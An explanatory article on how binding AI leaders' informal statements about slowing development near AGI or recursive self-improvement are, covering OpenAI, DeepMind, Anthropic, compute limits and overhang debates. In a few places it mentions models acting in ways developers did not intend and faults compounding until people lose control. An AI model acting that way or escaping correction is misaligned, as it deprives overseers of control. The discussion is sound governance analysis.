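# AI company leaders' informal statements about slowing down near AGI or recursive self-improvement

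## What these statements are and how to read them

For about a decade, the heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that AI development might have to slow down, pause or stay under some limit as the technology nears human-level ability or begins to improve itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft have all made such statements in interviews, essays and social media posts. This section considers what, if anything, these leaders have promised by making them.

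Some of these statements are forecasts that don't commit a company to any course of action. For example, in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Other statements describe what a company would do, but they depend on terms that different speakers use differently.

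### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in most fields. Leaders define both terms differently, which can change when a promise applies by years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, defines AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Under that definition, a company that promised caution "before superintelligence" could build AI that outperforms any individual expert without breaking its promise.

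Automated AI research means AI doing the work of AI researchers, from running experiments to choosing them. AI already does parts of this work. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay by Clark and Marina Favaro, describes a trial in which AI agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

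Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI systems. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for a process that runs without people. Favaro and Clark use the strictest definition, under which an AI must design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and they write that AI has not reached that point. In September 2026, Amodei, who runs the same company, described RSI as under way. The two statements don't necessarily contradict each other, since Amodei may be using a looser definition, but a promise to slow down "at RSI" would take effect at very different times under the two definitions.

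### How the loop works, and what may damp it

AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, training data and code. Those improvements make the next model more capable for the same computing power. The new model helps more than the old one did, and the cycle repeats. But each round uses up some of the easiest discoveries, so the next improvement takes more work to find.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show how these two forces work against each other. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double how efficiently such systems run. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the second lasts three months and the third four and a half, so progress continues but slows down.

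If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AI researchers finish it in a month and a half. Each later doubling is quicker again, so in theory infinitely many happen within eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it needs more. Eth and Davidson compared the speed of past software progress with the growth in the number of researchers, and judged that progress would probably speed up despite diminishing returns once AI did all of the research.

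Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the condition more generally. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating, with no added people or computing power, if

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries when the stock of past discoveries grows by 1 percent. It has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, the usual sign that ideas are getting harder to find. The AI loop is the product b × c, where b is the percentage gain in the rate of discovery when AI capability rises by 1 percent, and c is the percentage gain in AI capability when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient.

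By their rough calibration, acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model ability, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The actual figure since coding agents arrived is around 9 percent, but it has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. This conflicts less with Eth and Davidson's work than it seems to, because Eth and Davidson ask what happens after AI has taken over all of the research, and the 9 percent comes from a period when people still did much of it.

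A strong loop could also stall on steps that AI doesn't speed up. Experiments take computing power and time, and building chip factories takes longer. Genewein and colleagues think evaluation is one of the most likely obstacles, since a system can't keep improving itself unless someone or something can tell whether the new version is better. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem, because its AI writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

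### Why leaders talk of slowing at this point

The worry is mostly about having enough time for safety testing. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. A three-month safety test currently spans half a doubling. At the faster pace it would span one and a half to three doublings, so the testers would be reporting on a model well behind the newest one.

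The difficulty remains even with diminishing returns. In one of Eth and Davidson's cases where progress fizzles out, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 percent longer than the one before, yet AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

Rules could fall behind as well. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If progress came mostly from better software, a model below that threshold might come to match one above it. Favaro and Clark note that today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend. They warn that such faults could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models. Anthropic has also warned investors in its stock-market filing that its models might develop too fast for the company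 to put adequate safety measures in place, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

The approach to RSI looks like the last period when people can test, correct and regulate AI at roughly their own speed. It is also when a company would lose the most by stopping, since a rival that carried on could take the lead. Favaro and Clark concede that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up. This is why so many leaders make slowing down conditional on what other companies do.

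### Where a statement appears

Scholars of international relations commonly judge such statements by what the speaker would lose by going back on them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI, defining a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if they back down. The potential loss matters because, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains, listeners cannot simply believe a speaker who has an incentive to bluff. Company leaders have reasons to sound careful whether or not they would ever stop.

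The same paper distinguishes "sinking costs", where the sender spends money up front and cannot get it back, from "tying hands", where the sender loses something only by reneging. A company would be sinking costs if it left expensive computers idle. Talking about slowing down is at most tying hands, and how much a leader would lose by reneging depends a good deal on where the statement appears.

An interview remark is the least binding of these statements. The speaker was answering a question on the spot, colleagues may never have agreed with the answer, and going back on it brings only some embarrassment if anyone remembers it. A signed essay is harder to disown because the author chose every word, but it still commits only the author, and a board of directors can overrule a chief executive.

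A post in a company's own name remains the company's statement after its writer leaves, and regulators may take an interest in it. When AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce them. The law firm also noted that verbs such as "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies considerable leeway.

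A safety framework is a different sort of document, a published company policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It now has legal force in California, where the state's frontier AI act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that class. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

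That is modest, but it gives outsiders something to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with the documents OpenAI had released alongside its new models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group found none of the risk ratings the framework had promised, including one for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nobody could bring a comparable complaint about an interview remark, because it comes with no list of required documents to check.

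*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as one where companies design their own risk practices and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to address.

An informal statement is a public remark, post or signed essay by a company leader that is not part of the company's safety framework. The California act has some bearing on such statements because it forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule could plausibly apply to a false claim about safeguards already in place, but it would rarely apply to "we might slow down", which asserts almost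 nothing that could turn out false.

### Five questions

Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Readers can ask five questions about any statement on slowing down, which cover these three points and a little more.

1. What triggers it? The trigger may be something people can measure, such as a test result, or only a feeling that AGI is close.
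2. What action follows? "Slowing" might mean a halt to training, a delay before release, or pacing, which is slower growth in capability without a halt.
3. Does it depend on others? In a conditional pause, the speaker would stop or slow if others did the same. Favaro and Clark offer one on Anthropic's behalf: they expect the company would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.
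4. Who decides that the trigger has arrived, and who decides when work may resume?
5. How would outsiders know? Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, so the absence of news tells outsiders little.

A typical statement, invented here as an example, is "As we get close to superintelligence, we may all need to slow down." Nobody has fixed the point at which superintelligence begins, so "close" has no clear meaning, and "may need to" specifies no action. "We all" could mean that the speaker's company would slow down along with the others or that it would wait for them, and it is unclear who would decide. No future conduct could clearly break the statement. It still has some value as evidence because it records that the speaker considers slowing down conceivable, and critics can quote it later.

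The following statement, also invented, is precise: "If AI systems complete more than half of our research projects in any quarter without human direction, we will start no new pretraining run for 90 days, whatever our competitors do, and an outside auditor will count the projects and publish the result." Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The statement has a numerical trigger and a definite action, and it applies regardless of what rivals do. The auditor's count determines whether the trigger has been met, and everyone else can see the published result.

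The sentence still has loopholes. Managers could split or merge projects to keep the share under half, and people could disagree about what "without human direction" means. A run already in progress could continue, as could the later stages of training. The pause would end after 90 days whether or not anyone had made the models safer, and the sentence does not say the auditor must check that the company stopped. Being precise also does not make the sentence binding. If a chief executive said it in an interview, the company could drop it the next day. If the company wrote it into its framework, California's attorney general could sue over a breach, unless the company had revised the framework first.

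## First promises to slow down at the end, 2015 to 2022

In late February and early March 2015, Sam Altman published a two-part blog essay about "superhuman machine intelligence", his term at the time for superintelligence. He was president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that developing such a system was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the second part as another call for rules on AI.

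Altman proposed regulation in *Machine intelligence, part 2*. He hoped governments could "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which would hold back some developers but not the whole field. He wanted the rules to hinder innovation as little as possible, but he suggested tighter safeguards "beyond a certain checkpoint". Developers would then work only on computers cut off from any network, outsiders would review parts of the code, and self-improving software would need a person to intervene before each new iteration.

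Requiring a person to approve each iteration would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, because the rounds couldn't come faster than people could review them. Altman also wanted the first superintelligence to have no effect on the world except to detect other such systems under development. He admitted that nobody knew how to build any of this.

Altman left the checkpoint undefined and conceded that critics would be right to call his proposals too vague. He also doubted that the safeguards would prevent anything beyond accidents, because people would always be the weak link. But his essay proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, which might let someone other than the developer notice the checkpoint approaching. He answered the worry that regulation would only hand the lead to another country by saying that American companies were too far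 ahead for a little regulation to matter. He "especially" thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for reading drafts.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

Altman helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015. In 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, published its Charter, which expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

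Keeping this promise would slow AGI only indirectly. A leading developer with a rival close behind can't stop for long to test its system without losing the lead. Suppose OpenAI trails the leader by nine months and a third developer trails the leader by ten. The leader can spend up to nine months on extra safety work and still finish first if OpenAI competes, or up to ten if OpenAI drops out. OpenAI's researchers might contribute a good deal to that safety work, though they might also bring AGI forward if they helped with capability. Either way, the leader gains only a month, far less than it would if OpenAI were its only rival.

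The trigger includes a number, but it is a forecast that OpenAI would have had to make about a rival whose work it mostly could not see. OpenAI expected in the Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. If other developers also published less, each would know less about how close the others were. A rival's own forecast would not necessarily settle the matter either. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave better-than-even odds, but for an AI that trains its own successor and over more than two and a half years, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that his forecast did not meet the trigger. OpenAI would also have had to judge the rival value-aligned and safety-conscious, so it could avoid the commitment whenever it distrusted that rival.

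The clause was clearer about what OpenAI would do than about when. OpenAI would stop competing without waiting for anyone else to do so, which makes the commitment stronger than a pause that depends on others pausing, although the rival would still have had to agree to the help. The clause did not specify who would decide that the moment had come. Outsiders would probably notice if OpenAI abandoned its competing work, but they would have no way of knowing if its leaders privately concluded that a rival was two years from AGI and then carried on.

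The biggest gap in the promise is that it never applies while OpenAI is ahead. The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have enough influence over how AGI affects society, and the better OpenAI did at this, the less likely it was to have to keep its promise.

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. By April 2026, the company had published new principles without it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two documents and found no mention of stepping aside in the later one.

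Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expected "periods" in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers until they had dealt with serious safety problems well enough to proceed. This is broader than the Charter's clause in one respect, since it could hold OpenAI back even when OpenAI leads. But Altman specified no trigger, and he wrote "we expect" rather than the Charter's "we commit".

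### Hassabis and the gray zone

In March 2022, podcast host Hannah Fry asked Demis Hassabis whether his company, DeepMind, had a responsibility to hit pause at any point. She was interviewing him for *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, the final episode of a series DeepMind made about itself. According to a listener's transcript, *DeepMind: The Podcast*, Hassabis answered, "Potentially." He said that as developers got closer to the "gray zone", a phrase he credited to Fry, "the best thing to do might be to pause the pushing of the performance" of their systems.

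Researchers would use the pause to analyze the systems in detail, and maybe to prove mathematically what their limits were. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone has tried, a proof would cover every input that meets its assumptions. Hassabis had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao, and thought it more pressing than the most famous problems in mathematics. He pictured the best scientists assembling for the work like the Avengers.

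He thought AGI might arrive within a decade or two, and he also described some signs by which he would recognize that it was near. He expected a "middle zone" in which AI started to feel "interesting and strange". He was watching for a system that had a truly original idea, produced a new scientific theory that held up, or came up with its own problem to solve.

These signs are more concrete than Altman's checkpoint, but they leave a lot to judgment. In the Anthropic trial of 2026, people picked the problem and AI agents designed every experiment. Observers could disagree about whether the middle zone had begun or the agents were a very good research tool. Hassabis did not say who would call the pause or what finding would end it, and by saying "might" he left DeepMind free to do nothing.

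Later accounts of Demis Hassabis's caution often draw on a November 2022 interview, which TIME used in a profile published in January 2023. In it, he advocated "not moving fast and breaking things" and urged competitors to take more care. The profile does not mention a gray zone or include a promise to stop near AGI.

In early 2022, around the time of the podcast, DeepMind had to decide whether to publish a research result known as Chinchilla. It showed that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and how they could get more capability from the same computing power. DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing it would help less scrupulous companies release powerful models without safeguards. DeepMind published it, partly because, in Hassabis's words, "we weren't the only people to know". This broke no promise, since nobody thought the gray zone had arrived.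 But a developer considering a pause in the gray zone could make the same argument, because its rivals would probably know much of what it knew.

### A warning sign and the freedom to stop

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a long-standing topic, discussed the transcript soon after the episode came out. Some objected that Hassabis was assuming there would be a clear warning sign. They asked how sure he was that his signposts would appear before AGI, and early enough to leave time for the mathematics. They also asked why the mathematicians should wait until the systems felt strange if AGI might be less than a decade away.

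One argument for waiting to slow down is that weak systems may teach researchers little about dangerous ones. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This supports doing much of the safety research late, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will know in advance when to slow down.

Another reader suspected that Hassabis was counting on a safety committee to stop everything, and predicted that Google would ignore the committee once serious money was at stake. The reader pointed to WhatsApp, which later carried ads despite the terms its founders obtained when they sold it to Facebook.

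DeepMind's history mostly supports this objection. Google bought the company in 2014 for about $500 million. Hassabis told TIME he had turned down a larger offer from Facebook partly because Google was willing to accept DeepMind's ethical red lines. Press reports at the time described an independent ethics board as part of the deal. When TIME asked whether the board existed, Hassabis neither confirmed nor denied it.

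DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Alphabet, Google's parent company, for a legal structure that would keep any single corporation from controlling their AI. Their proposals included a partial spinout and an organizational form that nonprofits use. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. So Hassabis knew that Alphabet would keep legal control when he talked about a pause on the podcast less than a year later.

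DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, chaired an internal review committee that referred disagreements to the company's executives. When TIME asked her what would happen if those executives disagreed with Alphabet, she said the issue had not come up yet.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported that the company wanted to "significantly accelerate" progress and avoid falling behind in AI. The merger helped Hassabis's plan in one way, because he now ran the combined unit and could in principle halt both groups, whereas a pause at the old DeepMind would have left Google Brain free to carry on. But he was also leading Google's main effort to catch up with its rivals, so a halt would have hurt the parent company much more, and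 the parent company could overrule him.

Perrigo (2025) noted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that the pledge Hassabis had obtained from Google against military use of DeepMind's technology also no longer stood. That pledge was a firmer limit than the podcast remark about the gray zone because, unlike the remark, it had specific terms that another party had agreed to.

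In August 2026 Hassabis told staff in a memo that AGI felt "close at hand", which sounds much like the gray zone. In the same memo he announced that he was giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the unit, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called in his own memo for accelerating the work. Hassabis no longer runs the teams that would have to stop, though he may well have more time as chairman to argue for caution, and in 2026 he spoke of a pause if everyone agreed to one.

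### Recognizing the late stage

Altman's checkpoint, the Charter's two-year forecast and Hassabis's gray zone all postpone slowing down until a late stage of development and let developers work as fast as they like before then. In 2015 Altman wanted regulators to watch, but the Charter and Hassabis's podcast answer leave it to people inside the company to recognize when that stage has begun.

Altman's own essay gives good reasons to doubt that company leaders would recognize when to slow down. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he warned that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", in which case the sign would come too late to help much. He thought progress might also be so gradual that people barely noticed it, and then no particular day would look like the day to stop. He also described people's habit of deciding that a problem had never been very hard once a program could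 solve it, as they had done with chess. A company leader with that habit and a rival to beat could dismiss one sign after another and still believe that the gray zone lay ahead.

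## OpenAI's 2023 suggestions of limits on compute and capability growth

In the first half of 2023, OpenAI published two posts suggesting limits that developers might adopt as AI advanced. One suggested limiting growth in the compute (computing power) used for new models, and the other suggested limiting growth in the models' capabilities. Outsiders could track either kind of growth more easily than Hassabis's gray zone, but OpenAI did not commit to either limit.

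OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on February 24, 2023. OpenAI wrote that "at some point, it may be important" for the most advanced developers to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. In discussing AGI that could speed up its own progress, OpenAI said that a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from the first AGI to far more capable systems, would be easier to make safe, and that coordination "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. It added that society might need the time to adapt even if developers could solve the technical problems without slowing down.

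Altman wrote the second post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 22, 2023), with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project for existing developers to join, or the developers could agree to limit growth in frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", with a new international organization backing the agreement.

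They compared that organization to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The organization would inspect and audit every developer above some threshold and could restrict how widely they deployed their systems. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the organization might later require, and individual countries could then implement them.

### What the posts leave open

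The May post answers more of the five questions than the February one does, mainly because it includes an inspectorate.

| Question | February 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | "At some point" and "critical junctures", both undefined | The approach of superintelligence; a threshold for inspections, with no figure |
| What action follows? | Slower growth in compute for new models; an unspecified slowdown at the junctures | A yearly limit on capability growth, or one joint project |
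| Does it depend on others? | Yes, on agreement among the most advanced developers | Yes, on agreement among the leading developers |
| Who decides? | No one specified | An international authority for inspections; no one specified to set or lift the yearly limit |
| How would outsiders know? | Independent audits, and government insight into large training runs | Inspections, plus tracking of compute and energy use |

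Neither post gives a rate or a start date. A limit of tenfold growth in compute a year would have constrained hardly anyone in 2023, while a limit of 10 percent would have come close to a freeze. Without a start date, OpenAI could keep supporting both ideas indefinitely and never slow its own training.

The posts are also vague about whom a limit would cover and how. If each company may double its own largest training run every year, the initial leader keeps its lead in compute for as long as the agreement lasts. If one ceiling applies to every company, the others catch up with the leader, which loses the lead time it might have wanted for safety work later.

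Developers can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but not how capable the model will be. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, limits compute even though its drafters would rather limit capability. Under a yearly capability limit, a company might find after months of training that its model had exceeded the limit. The May post doesn't specify whether the company would then have to shelve the model or just wait longer before training the next one.

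A yearly limit on capability also needs a scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out in September 2024, so a limit of 7 points a year would halve the pace. Such a limit would depend on how well the index measures capability, and a company could try to score low on purpose. OpenAI's leaders discussed limits on capability again in November 2026, with a different measure.

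### Doubling compute instead of quadrupling it

Suppose the developers had agreed to at most double training compute each year. It was growing about fourfold a year, according to a 2024 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At that pace, compute grows 64-fold in three years (4 × 4 × 4). With yearly doubling, the same growth takes six years, so the agreement would delay it by three years.

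Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute at a higher rate, fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute grows 125-fold in three years. If it doubled every year, the same growth would take almost seven years.

But researchers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, and a limit on compute doesn't directly stop them. Say these improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of *a* each year, and carry on at the same pace under the limit. Doubling compute with threefold better methods is then worth as much as a sixfold increase in compute alone. The capability that developers would have reached in three years of fourfold growth now takes them

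3 × log(4*a*) / log(2*a*) years.

With no improvement in methods (*a* = 1), this gives the earlier figure of six years. With threefold improvement, it gives about four years and two months, so the limit adds 14 months. With tenfold improvement, the limit adds only about eight months.

Estimates of *a* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from three to sixty. Epoch AI thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, though much of this may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

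The same trend would gradually weaken the inspectorate's threshold, as it would California's. Regulators could keep lowering it, but *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous models might come to need so little compute that they could be trained on small clusters that nobody monitors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever listed the falling cost of building superintelligence among their reasons for thinking that stopping it altogether would be very difficult.

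*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It cataloged past innovations and calculated what share of them researchers could have developed under various caps.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that a compute limit could slow progress in methods more than a count of past innovations would indicate. Some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and may look modest until someone tries them at scale. Researchers under a cap could therefore have an idea without noticing how good it was. If progress in methods slowed in the same proportion as growth in compute, the delay would again be the full three years. If *a* is about three, the delay is probably between 14 months and three years, which is still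 useful.

The February limit would also not have covered the compute that a model uses when it runs, because OpenAI's wording, compute for "creating new models", would include only training. Developers have since learned to get better results from a finished model by giving it more compute for each answer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether thresholds should cover only pretraining, or also later training and the compute used to run a model.

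The capability limit in the May post avoids these problems in principle, because it applies to progress from every source. The draft treaty instead restricts research into better algorithms as well as compute. OpenAI did not suggest restricting such research in either post.

### The oil company comparison

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023), a blogger who often writes about AI risk, responded to the February post. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched by how well the company had listened, but then wonder whether climate change was already a real threat and why the company would keep pumping oil in the meantime.

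Alexander thought OpenAI had a better case than an oil company would. Every bit of warming does harm, whereas GPT-3 had hurt nobody. But he argued that harmless chatbots still use up time, because they speed up the whole field. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. (He suspected the forecasters had overreacted.)

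OpenAI answered that releasing AI gradually lets people adapt and researchers learn from real systems. Alexander replied that a company that meant this would wait after each release until society had adapted. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

He then worked out better answers that OpenAI could have given. One was that a careful developer with a two-year lead can use it to slow down only once, and should save it for the end, when safety research is most informative. He also considered that a frightening accident might lead governments and companies to cooperate, and that moving fast now might leave more time between the accident and superintelligence.

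He was skeptical of these answers. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so OpenAI had hardly any lead to save for later. The safety researchers he talked to were already fully occupied with existing models. And the plan depends on companies that have raced for years starting to act responsibly just when the stakes are highest. This last objection seems the hardest to answer, since nothing in either post would have made OpenAI stop.

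Alexander still welcomed the February post as better than nothing, but asked for firmer triggers. He suggested that the equivalent for ExxonMobil would be a legally binding promise to change course at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming.

### The compute overhang argument

Altman argued for developing AGI early largely because of hardware. In a January 2023 interview, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said the safest world was one in which AGI came soon and takeoff was slow. In the February post, he wrote that shorter timelines were more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

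A compute overhang is unused computing power that builds up while development is held back and allows a sudden jump once development resumes. If the first AGI arrives early, training it might take nearly all the compute anyone can assemble. Making it much more capable would then require more chips, and the factories that make them and the power plants that run them take years to build. If AGI arrives late, when chips are cheap and plentiful, a developer could scale up at once. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the same budget would pay for a training run about seven times as large after a five-year halt.

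This argument is hard to reconcile with the limit on compute growth that OpenAI suggested in the same post. If the compute used for training doubled each year while the compute available for it quadrupled, and the agreement collapsed after six years, developers could in theory increase training compute 64-fold at once. OpenAI could reply that it wanted the limit only near AGI, when extra time is most valuable. That would be consistent, but a sudden jump would also be most dangerous then.

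In *Cruxes for overhang*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) argued that a limit leads to a dangerous jump only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers can then quickly catch up to where they would have been. They probably couldn't catch up fully, because they learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. He suggested a ceiling that rises gradually. A limit on yearly growth is already such a ceiling, provided that nobody abandons it suddenly.

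In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), his colleague Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war and resumed in earnest only in 1963, when someone put a jet engine in a car. Drivers then broke the record repeatedly for two years.

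Heninger said overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a field during a ban, and suppliers have less reason to improve their product when a major customer stops buying. He still thought an overhang in AI was plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause. The evidence is suggestive at best, because few technologies have depended so heavily on an input improving this fast.

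The argument also works best if the leading developers already use most of the world's AI compute, so that they have little room to expand suddenly. But Epoch AI found in 2026 that a lot of AI compute was still outside the top companies, even though their compute had been growing faster than the world's total. Even an early start in 2023 would therefore have left spare hardware for developers to expand into.

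### Altman's chip plan

In February 2024, Fortune (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a project to build chip factories. Under the plan, OpenAI would work with investors, chipmakers and power suppliers. Fortune also reported that the upper figure was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023 and that Altman was already talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates.

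In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) objected that Altman had argued a year earlier for building AGI while compute was scarce, and was now trying to make it abundant. Lovely predicted that Altman would never raise $7 trillion, but pointed out that even 1 percent of that would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. He wanted Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

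In March 2024, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He did want heavy investment "to make a lot more compute", and a few minutes later he repeated that a short timeline with a slow takeoff was safest.

The best reply to Lovely is that an overhang consists of *unused* compute. Factories take years to build, and if developers use each new batch of chips as it arrives, capability rises with the supply and there is no stockpile to release. Altman's remarks to Fridman are consistent with this, since he expected demand for compute to behave like demand for energy, so that if compute were cheap enough, people would have AI reading their email all day.

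This deals with sudden jumps before AGI but does little for the period afterwards, so Lovely's objection mostly stands. A company can move chips from email to training a better model or running more copies of the one it has. By a rough estimate on AI Impacts' blog, OpenAI probably used about 10,000 chips to train GPT-4, while about 8 are enough to run it, so the training cluster could run more than a thousand copies. Altman argued in 2023 that a shortage of chips would hold back takeoff, and a much larger supply removes that constraint even if the chips were already in use.

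Limiting hardware may be the wrong way to slow AI development, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might discover algorithms efficient enough to run a thousand smarter systems on the same machines. They note that a human brain uses very little power compared with a data center, so there is plenty of room to make AI more efficient.

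Altman now expects a faster takeoff than he once did. In a 2026 interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he called this prospect "stressful and anxiety-inducing" and said OpenAI's internal AI was already speeding up its research.

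## Why most company leaders refused the 2023 pause letter

OpenAI wrote that it might be important "at some point" to limit the growth of compute. Less than a month later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, quoted that sentence in an open letter and added, "We agree. That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

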